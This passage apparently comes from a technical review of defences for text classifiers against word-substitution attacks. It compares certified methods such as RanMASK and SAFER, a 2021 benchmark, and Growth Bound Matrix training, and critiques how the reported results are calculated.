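Masking guarantees that the label stays the same when any two words are changed, which is a 10% edit cap. SAFER guarantees this for up to five changed words if the overlap is 90%, but for only one if the overlap is 60%, as might happen with a longer list of permitted synonyms. The better defence therefore depends on both the edit cap and the synonym list.

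Zeng and colleagues use a looser test than m > 2s. They multiply s by an estimate of how often copies that show a changed word vote for the correct label, and use the overall vote share as that estimate. If the vote in the 20-word review were 80% to 20%, their test would certify two words, while m > 2s would certify only one. But an attacker would change the most influential words, and copies that show those words probably vote correctly more often than average, so the certificates may be somewhat too generous.

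Masking 90% of the words certified at least half of AG News items against changes to any five words. Accuracy on unedited items was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when 40% of the words were masked, which certified against changes to one word. Sentiment classification was harder to protect. On SST-2, certifying against changes to two words lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%, because masking often hides the one word that carries the opinion.

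RanMASK doesn't need a synonym list because its calculation doesn't depend on what the new words are. Its guarantee therefore also covers changing "great" to "terrible", even though that edit should often change the label. A classifier with a very strong guarantee of this kind would miss real changes of opinion.

Ye and colleagues' method, SAFER, certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT, even if the attacker replaces every word with a listed synonym. This is possible because many words belong to small groups that share the same replacement set, so swapping one word in a group for another doesn't change the votes. Larger replacement sets overlap more but add more noise. With a convolutional network, raising the maximum set size from 20 words to 100 increased certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2% while barely changing accuracy on unedited reviews. With 1,000 words, accuracy on unedited reviews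 fell to 67.5%, probably because SAFER builds the sets from chains of synonyms and they became too broad. Jia and colleagues found that such chains put "good", "bad" and 19,120 other words in one group.

Later methods extend the voting approach. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random words, which gives a guarantee against insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies voting to large language models.

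### How the 2021 benchmark ranks defences

In their benchmark, Li, Xu and colleagues set the same limits for every attack. Attackers could use 50 substitutes per word and about 50 queries per word of text, and the similarity score had to be at least 0.84. The edit cap was 30% on AG News and 10% on IMDB, or about 13 words in an average news item and 20 in a review. These are some of the results for BERT against TextFooler:

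| Defence | Accuracy before, AG News | Accuracy after, AG News | Accuracy before, IMDB | Accuracy after, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% |

RanMASK beats SAFER on AG News but loses to it on IMDB. The edit cap may be part of the reason, but the texts also differ in length, and both defences used 100 copies of each news item but only 16 of each review. Li, Xu and colleagues varied the cap and the number of substitutes only for undefended BERT, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of these two settings on how the defences rank.

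SAFER's protection depends partly on its synonym list. In the table, that list differs from the attacker's. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave SAFER the attacker's list, its after-attack accuracy on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%, well above RanMASK's. They argue that tests should not give defences this advantage, because nobody can restrict a real attacker to a known list.

How a system combines its copies can also reverse the ranking. The table's figures come from averaging the classifier's raw scores across copies. When votes were counted instead, SAFER reached 78.6% on AG News and RanMASK reached 47.9%. Replacing one word often leaves the vote unchanged, so much of the gain may come from giving TextFooler less information. An attack that uses only the predicted labels would be a fairer test.

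### Growth Bound Matrix and S-GBT

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train a classifier to react less to any small change in its word vectors. Their Growth Bound Matrix, M, limits how fast each output can change with each input coordinate. If a replacement moves coordinate j by δⱼ, then

change in output i ≤ Σ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

Training adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss, which pushes these limits down. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also limits how quickly the sensitivity changes. Its bound adds ½ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|, where T limits the second derivatives. Training penalises both sets of limits.

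Either bound could certify a text if the largest possible change were too small to flip the label. But the "certified robust accuracy" in both papers' main results is accuracy after particular attacks, not a count of the texts that pass this check, so it is much weaker evidence than a proof.

A convolutional network trained with the Growth Bound Matrix was 90.2% accurate on unedited IMDB reviews and 76.3% accurate under the PWWS attack. With interval training, the figures were 81.7% and 75.9%. The two methods therefore protected about equally well against PWWS, but only interval training lost much accuracy on unedited reviews.

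With BERT, Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy on IMDB after a TextFooler attack, twice FreeLB++'s 45.3%, but the two figures come from different tests. Most of their figures for older defences match the 2021 benchmark, but they didn't follow its protocol for their own model. They attacked it on 500 reviews with TextFooler's default settings, following *Text-CRS* (2023), a study of voting-based certificates. RTD-Guard and S-GBT don't follow the benchmark's protocol either.

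S-GBT's reported gains over the Growth Bound Matrix, of up to 23.4 percentage points, seem to come from a change in the denominator. Bouri and colleagues count only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. They reuse the older figures for the Growth Bound Matrix, which apparently count all the sampled texts. Multiplying S-GBT's figures by its original accuracy puts the two on roughly the same basis. These are the results after the particle swarm attack:

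| Dataset and victim | GBM, before | GBM, after | S-GBT, before | S-GBT, after, as reported | S-GBT, after, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

On this basis, the 23.4-point gain on Yahoo becomes a loss of about 10 points. S-GBT also scores lower than the Growth Bound Matrix under the other two attacks, PWWS and the genetic attack, on both datasets and with both victim models.
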